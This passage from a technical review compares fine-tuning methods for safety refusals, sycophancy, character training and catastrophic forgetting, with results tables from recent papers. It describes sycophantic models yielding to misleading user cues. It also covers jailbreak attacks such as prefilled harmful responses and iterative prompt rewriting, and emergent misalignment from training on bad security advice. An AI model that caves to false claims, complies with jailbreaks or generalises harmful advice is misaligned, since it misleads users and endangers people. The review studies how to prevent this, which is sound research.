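The student's own responses have an advantage on harmless prompts because they are sampled without an instruction. On harmful prompts, they are closer to the student's usual output than another author's responses only if the instruction changes the responses that pass the filter less than switching authors would.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared this method with two others on five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. All the prompts came from the same dataset, SafeChain. These are averages over the five models:

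| Training | Harmful responses | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% |
| SFT on a 70-billion-parameter model's responses | 41.3% | 1.6% |
| SFT on the student's own filtered responses | 17.2% | 9.9% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 12.5% | 7.0% |

The two SFT runs differ in more than who wrote the data, because the student was told to refuse when it generated its samples. Better data from a teacher can narrow the gap. Lee and colleagues also tested STAR-1, a set of 1,000 responses that a larger model wrote guided by a safety policy. On StrongReject, a test of harmful requests, Qwen3-1.7B gave harmful answers 7.7% of the time after training on STAR-1 and 9.6% after training on its own responses. Training on its own responses worked clearly better on two other tests of harmful requests, and it also led the model to refuse fewer harmless requests.

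Self-distillation may have done better than SFT because refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens. Fu and colleagues compared the student with a copy of itself that had safety instructions in its context. Their token distributions differed most in the first ten tokens, especially on openings such as "Sure". SFT gives every token the same weight in the loss, while self-distillation has the most effect where the two distributions differ.

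The results against attacks fit this explanation. In one attack, the model has to continue a harmful response that the attacker has started. The success rate on the weakest model was 14.3% after SFT and 3.6% after self-distillation, and the other four models also improved. But when another model kept rewriting the prompt until it worked, self-distillation did worse than SFT on three of the five models. Fu and colleagues also chose their safety instruction from 30 candidates by how often it turned unsafe responses into safe ones, which may account for some of the overall gain.

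Self-generated data may also help when a developer trains a separate safety teacher. In an ablation from *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026), the best student came from a teacher trained partly on such data.

### Giving the same answer with and without a misleading cue

Many models answer correctly until the user says something misleading. A model may answer that 0.999... equals 1 when asked directly, but agree with a user who claims to have proved otherwise. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, had the model being trained answer the plain question, then used that answer as the SFT target for the same question with the misleading cue added. James Chua and colleagues had introduced this method earlier. The data are off-policy because the answers were sampled without the cue, but they come from the model itself.

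Stored responses can go out of date, which is one reason to generate new ones. Irpan and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In specification staleness, the developer's guidelines change. For example, if refusals should now include reasons, training on a dataset of one-line apologies will still produce the old style. In capability staleness, an older and weaker model wrote the responses, and the model being trained gets worse by imitating them. New samples avoid specification staleness only if the model already follows the new guidelines or the filter removes responses that don't.

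Irpan and colleagues compared consistency training with SFT on stored responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which uses the same loss but trains the student on another model's responses instead of its own. They also ran DPO, which uses a different loss, on the student's own responses. The chosen response was its answer to the plain question, and the rejected response was its answer to the misleading version. The table shows how often each model resisted a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

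| Student | Before training | SFT on stored responses | DPO on own responses | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 72.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 73.0% | 89.2% |

Consistency training did best on four of the five models. Training Gemini on stored responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo made it more sycophantic and cut its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 90.3% to 66.4%, compared with 89.1% after consistency training. This supports the idea of capability staleness, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was both weaker than Gemini and from a different developer, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. DPO made Gemini much more sycophantic even though Gemini had written both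 responses in each pair, so training a model on its own text does not guarantee a good result.

The jailbreak results are less clear. Here the stored refusals came from the previous generation of the same model family, and the training prompts were ones where the student refused the plain request but complied with the jailbreak. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of attacks that succeeded on ClearHarm, a jailbreak test, and the second is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests from WildJailbreak that the model answered.

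| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8%, 98.1% | 76.4%, 97.1% | 67.8%, 98.1% |
| SFT on stored refusals | 3.9%, 81.9% | 6.1%, 69.9% | 11.2%, 87.5% |
| DPO on own responses | 20.8%, 91.4% | 5.6%, 76.2% | 3.5%, 63.8% |
| Consistency training | 33.7%, 92.4% | 11.0%, 89.4% | 2.9%, 73.1% |

Training on stored refusals stopped more attacks than consistency training on both Gemma models, but it also led to more refusals of harmless requests. On Gemini, the pattern was reversed. Much of the difference may therefore come from how strongly each run pushed the model towards refusing. The test of harmless requests had only 105 prompts, so smaller gaps could be chance. Irpan and colleagues suggest that responses from the previous model generation may not be old enough to do much harm. On all three models, MMLU scores were 0.5 to 1.6 points lower with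 stored refusals than with consistency training, which is weak evidence of capability staleness.

Irpan and colleagues also tried training the model to have the same internal activations on both prompts instead of giving the same answer. This reduced sycophancy about as much but stopped far fewer jailbreaks. Both methods can only spread behaviour the model already has. If the model also gets the plain question about 0.999... wrong, consistency training teaches it to give the wrong answer to everyone.

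### Following written principles

A developer may want a model to apply general principles in situations its training data do not cover. Kirkby and O'Neill (2026), in *Dense, on-policy, or both?*, tested this for Baseten, a company that sells services for training and running models. They used a shortened version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on prompts about violence, crime and privacy. They gave the constitution only to a teacher or a judge, never to the student model.

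Kirkby and O'Neill then tested the models on 50 nonsense questions about unrelated subjects. In one, developers accept 64% of an AI tool's code suggestions, the share rises by 8 points each quarter, and the model has to explain how to reorganise code review once it reaches 100%. A good answer points out the false premise. To catch models that object to everything, they rewrote another 50 questions to make sense.

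| Training | Who wrote the responses | Result on nonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy self-distillation | Student | Clear improvement |
| Self-distillation on the teacher's text | Copy of the student with the constitution | No improvement |
| Reinforcement learning with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | Student | No improvement |
| SFT on refined answers, student as judge | Student | No improvement |
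| SFT on refined answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | Student | No improvement |

To produce the refined answers, a judge compared each of the student's responses with the constitution, and the student rewrote those that failed, for up to three rounds. This filtering and refining was not enough here, even with a much stronger judge. The version with Claude as judge was also the only one that became less helpful on the sensible questions. On-policy self-distillation raised the 4-billion-parameter model to about the level of Gemini 3 Pro on the nonsense questions.

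This is a small experiment on one model with one constitution. With 50 questions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. The run on the teacher's text also used a loss designed for the student's text, so ordinary SFT on the same responses might have done better. The methods rank in the same order that Fu and colleagues found on refusals, but their filtered SFT still worked well. Filtered data may be good enough for teaching a behaviour on similar prompts but less effective at getting a model to apply a principle to unrelated ones.

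A larger study, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), gives mixed results. The researchers wanted models to avoid large gambles with money and other resources, on the theory that a misaligned but cautious AI would rather accept a deal with people than rebel. They defined the desired caution with the utility function $u(x)=-e^{-0.01x}$, under which a 50% chance of winning $100 is worth the same as a guaranteed $38. They trained two Qwen and two Gemma models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, by on-policy distillation from a copy of the same model that had a written character description in its prompt. For comparison, they also used SFT and DPO on stored answers to multiple-choice questions about gambles.

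On new questions in the multiple-choice format, the distilled models were competitive with those trained on stored answers, even though they had never trained on that format. Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words or having the model act through a software tool. The best distilled Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained on stored answers. Gemma models trained on stored answers did as well as the distilled ones or better.

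These figures favour distillation somewhat, because they come from the best of twelve character descriptions. The two approaches also used different prompts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who wrote the responses. As a side effect, distillation made all four models prefer immediate rewards more strongly, and it made the largest Gemma model so cautious that it turned down gambles it should have accepted.

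*Open Character Training* (2025) describes another character-training method, which uses the kind of preference pair that did worst in Wang and colleagues' safety tests. A larger model with a character description in its prompt writes the chosen responses, and the student writes the rejected ones without the description. The method adds an SFT term and a KL penalty to DPO, which may prevent some of the harm to safety. Dhoot and colleagues cite the paper's finding that the trained characters withstood adversarial prompts better than characters created with a system prompt alone.

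The student's own text can also spread bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4.1 models trained on bad security advice written by either GPT-4.1 itself or Qwen3-32B. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions too. When the training prompts openly asked for a poor recommendation and the test prompts contained a cue linked to the training data, models trained on Qwen's text gave misaligned answers to some test questions up to 29.8% of the time, while models trained on GPT-4.1's own text never did.

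When the training prompts were ordinary security questions, the advantage disappeared. Without the cue, the misalignment rate was 76.8% with GPT-4.1's own text and 56.3% with Qwen's. This is probably because GPT-4.1 readily writes bad advice when asked, so training it to do so changes little, whereas it would rarely give the same advice in reply to an ordinary question, so training on such replies teaches it a new and harmful behaviour even when the text is its own.

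## Effects on abilities the training was not meant to change

Training a model on one task can make it worse at tasks that aren't in the training data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model trained to correct false proofs might become worse at programming. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly show that a model forgets little when it trains on fresh samples of its own, and that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on text by people or other models can make it forget a lot. The experiments point to different causes and give conflicting results on whether a single batch of the model's own samples is enough to prevent forgetting.

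### Human-written solutions without their unlikely tokens

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, used supervised fine-tuning to train models on either Python problems or competition mathematics. They tested each model on the other subject and on school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions and database queries. Some models trained on the human-written solutions in the datasets. Others trained on their own solutions, with each model generating 32 per problem and the researchers keeping the correct one with the lowest perplexity. A third group trained on human solutions that the models themselves had rephrased.

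For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the Python solutions had an average perplexity of 4.83 when people wrote them, 1.69 when the student rephrased them and 1.16 when the student wrote them. Each cell below gives the relative change in score on the other tasks, followed by the change on the task used for training.

| Student and training task | Human-written | Rephrased | Student's own | Human-written, unlikely tokens masked |
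|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Python | −34.7%, −2.2% | −5.3%, −9.6% | +3.1%, +1.6% | −0.2%, +3.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | −14.1%, −17.8% | −1.1%, +4.8% | +0.3%, +9.6% | −0.3%, +6.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Python | −38.2%, −21.8% | −3.2%, −4.7% | −8.1%, +5.7% | +0.4%, 0.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, mathematics | −36.7%, −22.8% | −14.1%, −28.8% | −1.7%, +9.1% | −2.9%, +7.8% |

Training Llama on a few hundred human-written Python solutions cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 72.6% to 18.5%, while training it on its own solutions raised its accuracy to 78.4%. Whether its own solutions were correct made little difference on tasks other than Python. When all of them were wrong, Llama still scored 77% on GSM8K, although its Python score fell from 59.3% to 56.1%.

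For the last column, Wu and colleagues went back to the human-written solutions and excluded from the loss every token with a perplexity above 2.5, meaning a probability below 0.4 under the student. The student still read these tokens as context but did not learn to produce them. This masked 20% to 24% of the tokens and prevented nearly all of the forgetting. It took about five minutes of GPU time for the Python data, compared with 17 hours for Llama to generate and check its own solutions. Wu and colleagues also varied the threshold for Gemma on Python:

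| Tokens left out of the loss | Share of tokens | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −38.2% |
| Probability below 0.001 | 6% | −2.9% |
| Probability below 0.04 | 12% | −2.5% |
| Probability below 0.1 | 15% | −0.7% |
| Probability below 0.4 | 24% | +0.4% |
| Probability below 0.67 | 26% | −0.3% |
| Chosen at random | 25% | −8.6% |
| The most likely tokens | 25% | −7.9% |

Masking the least likely 6% of tokens removed most of the damage to other tasks. But masking random tokens also removed much of it, which is hard to explain if only unlikely tokens do harm. The results for Llama were more consistent with that explanation. Its scores on other tasks fell by 40% with random masking and by 33% when the most likely tokens were masked, about the same as with no masking.

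Human-written text did little damage once masking spared the student from learning its unlikely tokens, which shows that human authorship is not harmful in itself. The size of the weight change doesn't fully explain the damage either. Wu and colleagues used weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of restraining training, to keep the weight change on unmasked human text about the same size as with masking, but the student still lost 11% on other tasks.

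The damage depends on the learning rate. At a rate 200 times lower, training on human-written Python solutions reduced Llama's performance on other tasks by only 1.6% and slightly raised its Python score. The damage also depends on the model, since Gemma-2-9B improved on the other tasks after training on unmasked human solutions.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) links forgetting to a particular kind of unlikely token, the "confident conflict", to which the student gives a low probability while giving nearly all the probability to a different token. Such tokens are common in SFT data and rare in the student's own samples, and masking them nearly eliminated forgetting. The SFT gradient may explain why. If the target token has a probability of 0.01 and a single other token has the remaining 0.99, one step of size 1 lowers that other token's logit by 0.99. If 99 other tokens share the rest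 equally, each of their logits falls by only 0.01. Training on a confident conflict therefore sharply lowers the logit of a single token that the model had already learned to predict.

### Finding a nearby solution

A different explanation is that forgetting depends on how far training moves the student's output distribution. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT data were correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. More training usually increases both learning and forgetting, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach.

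Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no change on six general benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached similar accuracy only by weakening other abilities, mathematics most of all. The same trade-off appeared on chemistry in SFT runs with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The best predictor of forgetting was a KL divergence measured on prompts from the new task:

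$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{new}}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

This measure averages over the original model's outputs, so it is large when the student has stopped giving answers it used to give. A quadratic function of this measure explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

In a toy experiment, a small network had learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits by parity, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. The experimenters then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The shift in the network's outputs on the digits, measured by KL divergence from the original network, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the network's weights explained at most 58%.

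The parity task shows why some correct answers can change a model more than others. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 18% and each odd label 2%. Filtering its own labels gives a target with 20% on each even label, which is 0.11 nats from the network's distribution. A dataset that labels every even number "0" is equally accurate, but its target is 1.71 nats away.

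When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal ran SFT on labels from the accurate distribution nearest to the starting network's, the network forgot even less than under reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. So the choice of targets, rather than SFT itself, caused the forgetting in this task.

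An experiment on the chemistry task tested whether the protection against forgetting comes from training on the student's own samples or from lowering the probability of wrong answers. It compared GRPO with filtered SFT, which trained only on the student's correct samples and drew fresh ones at every update. Both preserved other abilities about equally well. SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, trained on stored correct and incorrect responses from other sources and caused about as much forgetting as ordinary SFT. Comparing filtered SFT with SimPO is close to comparing filtered self-generated data with stored preference pairs, although DPO's reference model might have kept the student closer to where it started.

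Filtering a model's responses gives the distribution closest to the model's own in which every response passes. The model may be unable to match that distribution exactly in training, so it moves as close as it can, then samples and filters again. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove that, under certain conditions, this process converges to the policy closest to the starting model among all the passing policies the model can represent. Neural networks don't generally meet these conditions, so the proof explains why training tends toward that policy but doesn't guarantee that it gets there.

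A small divergence on the new task also does not guarantee that other abilities survive. *TMS* (2026) proves a bound on how much the score on another task can change, but it requires the divergence on that task's prompts. For a score from 0 to 1, the change is at most the average of $\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$ over those prompts. A divergence of 0.02 nats on every prompt limits the change to 20 percentage points, and at 0.5 nats the bound allows any change.

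### One batch of the student's own samples may not be enough

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether it matters who wrote the training responses and how recently they were written. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or the number puzzle Countdown, then measured the average drop in score on the other tasks, mathematics and two safety tests. One SFT run used correct responses from Llama-3.3-70B, and another used correct responses that the model being trained had written before training. The table shows the average drop in percentage points for the two smallest models.

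| Student and training task | SFT on 70B model's responses | SFT on student's initial responses | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction following | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction following | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

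In three of the six cases, training on the student's own initial responses caused more forgetting than training on the larger model's. This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, whose students also trained on a single batch of their own solutions and forgot little. But Chen and colleagues trained much more heavily, using 10,000 to 13,000 prompts per task, compared with a few hundred for Wu and colleagues' Python training, and a higher learning rate for these two models. A lower rate reduced forgetting but left the student worse at the new task, even after more passes over the data.

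Drawing new samples at the start of each epoch fixed most of the problem. In tests on two Qwen models, SFT on these samples matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT on the 70-billion-parameter model's responses, with little or no forgetting. Chen and colleagues also ruled out two other features of GRPO as the main cause of its low forgetting. Removing its KL penalty made little difference in most runs, and REINFORCE, which lacks GRPO's comparison with the group average, learned less but forgot almost as little.

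The multilingual experiments described earlier also show that SFT on a model's own responses can harm other abilities. When Zhang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter aya model this way on its highest-scoring responses in seven languages, its average benchmark score fell by 7.4 points. DPO on pairs of its own responses left the score almost unchanged, but the learning rate was 40 times higher for SFT, so the loss function may not explain the difference.

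Chen and colleagues explain the benefit of fresh samples with a simulation in which the student's distribution has two humps, one for existing knowledge and one for its current answers to the new task. Reverse KL, which trains on the student's own samples, moves the second hump towards the right answers and leaves the first in place. Forward KL trains on samples from the target, to which the student gives almost no probability, and raises their probability partly by taking it from existing knowledge. If the student has only one hump, reverse KL causes slightly more forgetting than forward KL. Reverse KL also starts to cause forgetting when the right answers are very far from the student's current ones.

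Their results weaken the case that forgetting generally follows KL divergence. The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52 across their runs. Qwen2.5-1.5B diverged by 3.0 nats under SFT on its own MMLU responses and lost 14.0 points, but diverged by 34.9 nats under GRPO on Countdown and lost only 0.9. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six runs per comparison. KL divergence may be useful for comparing runs on one task, but comparing its values between tasks seems unsafe.

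### Self-distillation

On-policy self-distillation also trains the student on text it generates during training, and it can use demonstrations that the student could not have written. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool use, science questions and medical questions one after another. With self-distillation, the model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with SFT on the demonstrations, each skill declined as soon as training on the next began. Distillation on general prompts after SFT, which is the repair method from Thinking Machines, restored only some of the lost abilities.

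The student could also use new facts more flexibly when it learned them through self-distillation than through SFT. After training on articles about natural disasters in 2025, the self-distilled model scored 89% on direct questions, compared with 80% for the SFT model. On questions that used the facts indirectly, the self-distilled model scored 98% and the SFT model scored 80%.

Olmo-3-7B-Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, but the medical demonstrations contained answers without such reasoning.

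| Training | Accuracy on medical questions | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 4,612 tokens |
| SFT on demonstrations | 23.5% | 3,273 tokens |
| Self-distillation | 43.7% | 4,180 tokens |

SFT made the model worse at the task it was trained on, apparently because the model also learned to reason less. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much compute as SFT and four times as long. It also needs a student model that can make good use of a demonstration in its context. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with SFT, while a 14-billion-parameter model did seven points better.

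Two theoretical papers suggest why training on correct demonstrations can overwrite unrelated skills, though both analyse models much simpler than a language model. *Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) models reasoning as a path through a graph, with many routine steps and a few difficult ones. If the teacher's hint lists only the difficult steps, self-distillation changes only the parameters for those steps. SFT on the whole path also changes the parameters for the routine steps, which other tasks may need to take differently. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier and finds that fitting a task's preferred style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers, even if every demonstration is correct.

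Self-distillation does not necessarily find the solution nearest the original model, because the teacher's context can change other aspects of its answers besides correctness. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives the extra divergence this causes and concludes that it should increase forgetting, but this assumes the disputed link between KL divergence and forgetting. An informal result from nrehiew suggests that the teacher matters less than expected. A teacher damaged by SFT scored 28.6% on a coding benchmark, and the student distilled from it scored 29.7%. A teacher trained by reinforcement learning scored 32.0%, and its student scored 31.4%. The first student's lead over its damaged teacher is only about one point, which could be noise.

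### Training on another model's chat answers

The researchers who introduced the term "off-model" tried a milder kind of training in 2026. They ran SFT on other models' answers to ordinary chat prompts from the Alpaca dataset, then tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Most students kept their scores on MMLU and instruction following, but some got much worse at competition mathematics, especially the harder problems. The mathematics problems require long chains of reasoning, whereas MMLU requires only a single answer letter.

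Weak teachers only partly explained the loss of ability, since Qwen students lost ability even when the answers came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are stronger models. The perplexity of the teacher's answers under the student predicted the loss of ability only weakly. Lists of three-digit numbers from another model had a higher perplexity than that model's chat answers but did much less harm.

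The experimenters concluded that SFT had pushed the students into a reasoning style they used poorly. For example, Qwen models normally lay out their mathematics in a structured format, but they stopped doing so after training on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The experimenters use "reasoning style" to cover formatting, how a model splits up a problem, and how it checks its steps. A model that has practised reasoning in one style may reason poorly in another, even if it still knows the mathematics.

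Several results support this account:

- A small amount of SFT on chat answers that the student had written before the off-model training restored most of the lost ability, although these answers had nothing to do with the benchmarks.
- Students also improved when the experimenters started their responses with text from the original student.
- The experimenters trained a student on two kinds of data, each with its own label in the system prompt. At test time, its mathematics suffered only under the label for the off-model data.
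- Two Qwen models that can reason before answering lost less ability when they trained with reasoning off and took the tests with it on, because SFT had never touched their reasoning.

The recovery was not always complete. When all the weights were trained instead of using LoRA, the Qwen models recovered fully but Llama-3.3-70B did not. Drawing up to 64 attempts per problem narrowed but did not close the gap between one trained student and its original model. Some of the loss may therefore be in ability, not just style.

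The control was the set of pirate answers described earlier, which the students had written themselves. Training on them did little or no harm, except on the instruction-following test, which directly penalises some features of pirate talk.

### Unlikely tokens, distance or style?

Masking cannot show which of these explanations is right, because it would help under any of the three. The tokens to which a student assigns low probability also carry another author's style, and leaving them out keeps the student closer to its original distribution.

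The number lists separate the effect of perplexity from that of style, because the student model gave them low probability but they contained no reasoning to imitate. They don't rule out an effect from confident conflicts, where the training text contradicts a prediction to which the model gives high probability. The model spreads its probability widely over the next number in a list, so the lists produce few such conflicts.

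The pirate control is more informative. Under the ordinary prompt, a student confidently predicts that its answer will not begin like a pirate's, so the data should contain confident conflicts, and learning from them changes the student's outputs a great deal. Yet the student could still do mathematics, presumably because the reasoning in the pirate answers was its own. This favours unfamiliar reasoning over unlikely tokens or distance as the explanation for lost abilities. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the student may assign fairly high probability to the rest of an answer once it has begun in pirate talk. A stronger test would compare training on pirate answers with training on another model's answers, with the two datasets matched for confident conflicts and for the resulting KL divergence.

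Style could also explain part of the damage that Wu and colleagues found. The human-written Python solutions are short programs, and a model that learns to answer briefly will do badly on problems that need several steps. This fits the results for Gemma-2-2B, whose accuracy after this training fell by two thirds on GSM8K but by only 4% on multiple-choice science questions. Answer format can also affect scores. After Mistral-7B trained on human-written competition mathematics, its GSM8K score fell from 31.7% to zero, although its score on competition mathematics barely changed. The GSM8K test accepts only answers written after a particular marker, which the model had probably stopped using.

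Chen and colleagues' students lost up to 35 points after training on their own correct responses, which unfamiliar style cannot easily explain. Heavy training on a narrow task seems to do damage whoever wrote the data, and fresh samples protect against it. A developer who sees a drop can check whether the skill is gone by briefly training the student on its own earlier answers to general prompts. If the ability returns quickly, the skill was still there and training had mostly changed how the student responds.

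### DPO on another model's pairs

In the discussion of the off-model experiments, one experimenter reported that DPO on another model's pairs had not reduced the students' abilities. A plausible reason is that both responses in each pair share the other model's style, so the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one largely cancel out. This evidence is informal, with no published scores. It also differs from the result for SimPO, which caused about as much forgetting as SFT, though SimPO, unlike DPO, has no reference model.

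DPO was also worse at teaching some behaviours. The experimenter trained Qwen3-30B on pairs of answers written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one in pirate speech and one normal, with the pirate answer marked as preferred. Qwen3-30B did not learn to talk like a pirate, even with longer training and a higher learning rate.

The DPO loss may explain this. Suppose the student gives the normal answer a log-probability of −60 and the pirate answer −240. With $\beta=0.1$, shifting the margin by 30 nats in the pirate answer's favour lowers the loss to 0.05, but the pirate answer is still 150 nats less likely than the normal one. A lower $\beta$ requires a larger shift to reach the same loss. When the experimenter lowered $\beta$, the student sometimes talked like a pirate, but it got worse at chat and mathematics and sometimes wrote only a long string of repeated symbols.

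Another participant had more success by making the behaviour more likely before training. The participant asked the larger Qwen3-235B, in both training and testing, to play a fictional character, and it talked like a pirate in about 60% of its responses to new prompts.
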